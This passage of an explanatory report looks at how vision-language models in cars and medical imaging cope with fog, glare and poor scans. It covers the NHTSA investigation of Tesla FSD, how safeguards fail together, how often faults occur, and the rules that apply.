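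DRIVE AV debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where NVIDIA says the end-to-end network does the core driving and the conventional system acts as a guardrail. The driver still has to supervise. Potter reported in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* in October 2026 that none of NVIDIA's European robotaxi, van and truck projects was yet running as a full commercial service.

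Chinese carmakers already sell cars with vision-language-action models. Li Auto's i8 and i6 SUVs, which reached customers in August and September 2025, include one as standard, and orders for the two passed 100,000 by the end of that year. XPENG planned to begin fully rolling out its second-generation model in late March 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. The new design no longer uses a language model to translate between camera input and driving actions, so tests that grade written answers are a poor guide to its performance. XPENG describes the system as supervised, but its robotaxi uses the same model with cameras only, and S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* reports plans for fully autonomous service by 2027.

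Medical VLMs are at an earlier stage. The review *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (2026) describes their uses in radiology and pathology as emerging and calls for prospective clinical trials, which follow new patients instead of testing on stored images. In a hospital, such a model might draft a report for a radiologist to correct and sign. When people upload scans to a chatbot at home, no radiologist checks the output, so tests of the model alone apply most directly to them.

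### Safeguards that benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks usually test a model by itself. In a complete system, other parts may stop an error before it does harm:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | A stopped car that glare or fog hides from the cameras | A misread sign or traffic light |
| Sensor-health check | A dirty, blinded or dead camera | Damage that the check doesn't recognize |
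| Check on the planned path | A path through a known obstacle | An obstacle that the system never detected |
| Fallback maneuver, such as slowing or stopping | A fault that another part has noticed | A fault that nothing has noticed |
| Image-quality gate | An unreadable scan | A readable scan that the model gets wrong |
| Radiologist's review | An invented fracture on a clear image | A disease that the poor image hides from the radiologist too |

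There is little published evidence on how often these safeguards catch a confident wrong answer. Waymo says that its path check blocks plans that risk a collision, but doesn't report in its two posts how many bad plans the check stops or misses. The company also reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That figure describes the whole system, so the VLM could still be mediocre if the other parts correct its mistakes.

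An outside correction can work, as it did when Cercola and colleagues used an obstacle's exact position to adjust Alpamayo-1.5's path. A real car would have to get that position from its own sensors, so the correction would be only as accurate as the sensor readings.

It also matters whether two safeguards fail at the same time. Suppose each misses a share $p$ of hazards, and the correlation between their failures is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

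$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two systems each miss 5% of hazards and their failures are unrelated, both will miss 0.25% of hazards. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 2.6%, about ten times as many. Two networks reading the same foggy image are likely to fail together, whereas glare doesn't affect radar. This is a good reason to use different kinds of sensors. Waymo describes its path check as independent, but the network that plans the paths also produces signals for checking them, so the planner and the check may fail together.

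Extra sensors help only if the software uses them well. At the most severe level of darkness, adding intact lidar to the cameras did not improve RoboDriveVLM's performance. In medicine, an image-quality check built from the models Cheng and colleagues tested would let most unreadable scans through.

### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating it in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

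FSD uses only cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

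In March 2026 the US auto safety regulator moved its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, to assess whether FSD detects poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and this stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

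In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the information missing from public tests of sensor-health checks (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It requested the number of correct, missed and false detections for two versions of the check, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data behind them. It asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility and what tradeoffs followed, because a check that raises fewer false alarms may miss more real problems. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

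NHTSA gave Tesla until September 23 to finish answering eight of the questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The case appears to still be open in early December 2026, with no recall announced.

It is unclear whether FSD contains a language model. NHTSA's documents don't mention one. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens Tesla's descriptions of its system to designs based on large language models, but that doesn't establish what runs in the car. The crashes are therefore evidence about camera-only driving and sensor-health checks, and only indirectly about VLMs. They do resemble one VLM result, in which Qwen3.5-9B's confidence stayed steady as glare lowered its accuracy.

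### Does simulated damage predict real damage?

To find out, researchers would need to test the same models on the same task with both kinds of damage, preferably on the same scenes or patients. The closest comparisons don't meet all these conditions, and model rankings don't agree well across them.

In driving, Gemini 3 did best on naturally degraded frames and specialist detectors did best on artificially damaged ones, but the scenes also differed. In medicine, MedGemma was the steadiest model under Cui and colleagues' simulated damage and the least steady on Cheng and colleagues' eye photographs with real defects, but the two studies also used different images, questions and competing models. These other differences may explain the changes in ranking.

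Fog shows why simulated and real damage could affect a model differently. In real fog, an object's contrast falls with its distance $d$. The standard formula for the resulting image is

$$I' = I\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ its density. If an object 100 meters away keeps 5% of its contrast, $\beta$ is about 0.03, and an object 20 meters away keeps 55%. The fog program that Mammen and colleagues used ignores distance. It fades near and far objects by similar amounts, so a test with it could miss the main danger of fog for a fast car, which is seeing a stopped vehicle too late.

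Real conditions also occur together, such as rain at night with oncoming headlights, whereas most tests apply one type of damage at a time. Cars can also counter some of these conditions. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility generally excludes rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can handle, but DriveBench includes both.

Naturally poor X-rays often come from sicker patients, so real damage isn't automatically the better test. Repeated scans of the same patient, like the pairs that Zhu and colleagues collected, avoid most of this problem. Recordings of the same road in fog and in clear weather would help similarly with driving models.

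### How often faults occur

A large drop in accuracy matters little if the fault almost never happens. The expected number of extra errors among $N$ images is

$$E = N \sum_k f_k\,\Delta_k\,(1 - d_k)$$

where $f_k$ is how often fault $k$ occurs, $\Delta_k$ is the accuracy it costs, and $d_k$ is the share of the resulting errors that safeguards catch.

Suppose a hospital asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B one question about each of 10,000 MRI scans and has no safeguards. The accuracy losses below come from Xu and colleagues' test, but the frequencies are hypothetical.

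| Artifact | Share of scans | Accuracy lost | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliasing | 0.1% | 23.0 points | 2.3 |
| Banding | 5% | 1.6 points | 8 |

Banding causes more than three times as many extra errors as aliasing, although it is far milder. If aliasing also affected 5% of scans, it would cause 115 extra errors. Either way, the model would make more errors unrelated to artifacts. Its accuracy on clean scans was 77.0%, so it would get about 2,300 questions wrong even if no scan had an artifact.

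Fault frequency can also change which model looks more robust. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare cost Qwen3.5-9B 12.6 points and lens occlusion cost it 1.2, while Alpamayo-1.5 lost 4.9 and 6.4. If glare is four times as common as occlusion, Qwen loses 10.3 points on an average damaged frame and Alpamayo 5.2. If occlusion is four times as common, Qwen loses 3.5 and Alpamayo 6.1. A benchmark that gives every corruption equal weight in effect assumes that they are all equally common, which is unlikely for any real fleet. (Alpamayo was more accurate than Qwen under both faults, so it would still be the better choice on this task.)

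The number of wrong answers on a test doesn't measure how often a car would crash. A car driving into the sun for a minute makes hundreds of plans from similarly bad images, so its errors come in long runs. One such run at highway speed may do more harm than many scattered errors in a parking lot.

The Tesla crashes don't give a rate either. There were nine among 3.2 million vehicles, but a useful rate would require the distance driven using FSD in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility. It also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to underreporting.

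### What the rules require

None of the main regulations sets a minimum score on corrupted images. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. As adopted in 2024, the Act treats medical software that needs an outside safety assessment as high-risk, but its obligations for such software apply from August 2027 at the earliest. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle rules. Lawmakers must bring those rules into line with the Act's requirements over time.

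The US federal rule for software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose disease (21 CFR 892.2090) requires performance testing. The label must also list situations in which the software may fail, and the rule gives poor image quality as an example. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot whose maker says it isn't for diagnosis may fall outside this rule.

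US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect. The most relevant technical standard is ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when a working system isn't good enough for the conditions, such as a camera facing a low sun. Developers identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the system in them, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. PeSOTIF, the set of difficult road scenes on which Zhou and colleagues tested Gemini 3, takes its name from this standard. Carmakers can use corruption tests for some of this work, but a good score wouldn't satisfy the standard by itself, because developers also have to consider how often each condition occurs and what harm could follow.

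### Do the tests justify holding back deployment?

People who want to delay deployment can cite models that keep giving confident answers when the images no longer show the scene, without warning the driver or a backup system. NHTSA found a similar failure on real roads. Supporters of delay think a company should have to prove that its system detects bad images before the public relies on it.

The best objection to applying these results to whole systems is that the tests measure only one component. A car with radar, lidar and a path check may be safe even if its VLM is unreliable in fog. If a system crashes less often than human drivers, delaying it would lead to more deaths. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo found purely end-to-end systems not safe enough at its scale, although Waymo competes with companies that build them. The objection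 is convincing for systems with independent sensors and a long safety record, but not for a camera-only robotaxi that has yet to build such a record or a chatbot that reads scans for patients.

Critics can argue that many of the tests, including DriveBench, used old models and artificial conditions. Newer models are much more accurate on clean images, and Gemini 3 did better on real rain, snow and glare than older tests would suggest.

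But the newest large models are not the ones steering cars. Alpamayo 2 Edge has fewer parameters than any of the open general-purpose models in DriveBench, though better training may make up for that. Alpamayo-1.5, also a recent model, planned paths into plainly visible stationary obstacles. NVIDIA has since trained Alpamayo 2 Edge in closed-loop simulation, and reports a 48.9% improvement in closed-loop driving over the best version without that training. The training could correct the weak braking, but the model still receives the car's motion history, the input that dominated Alpamayo-1.5's choice of speed. Testing Alpamayo 2 Edge on Cercola and colleagues' paired scenes, with and without an obstacle, would show whether the cameras now have enough influence on when the car brakes.
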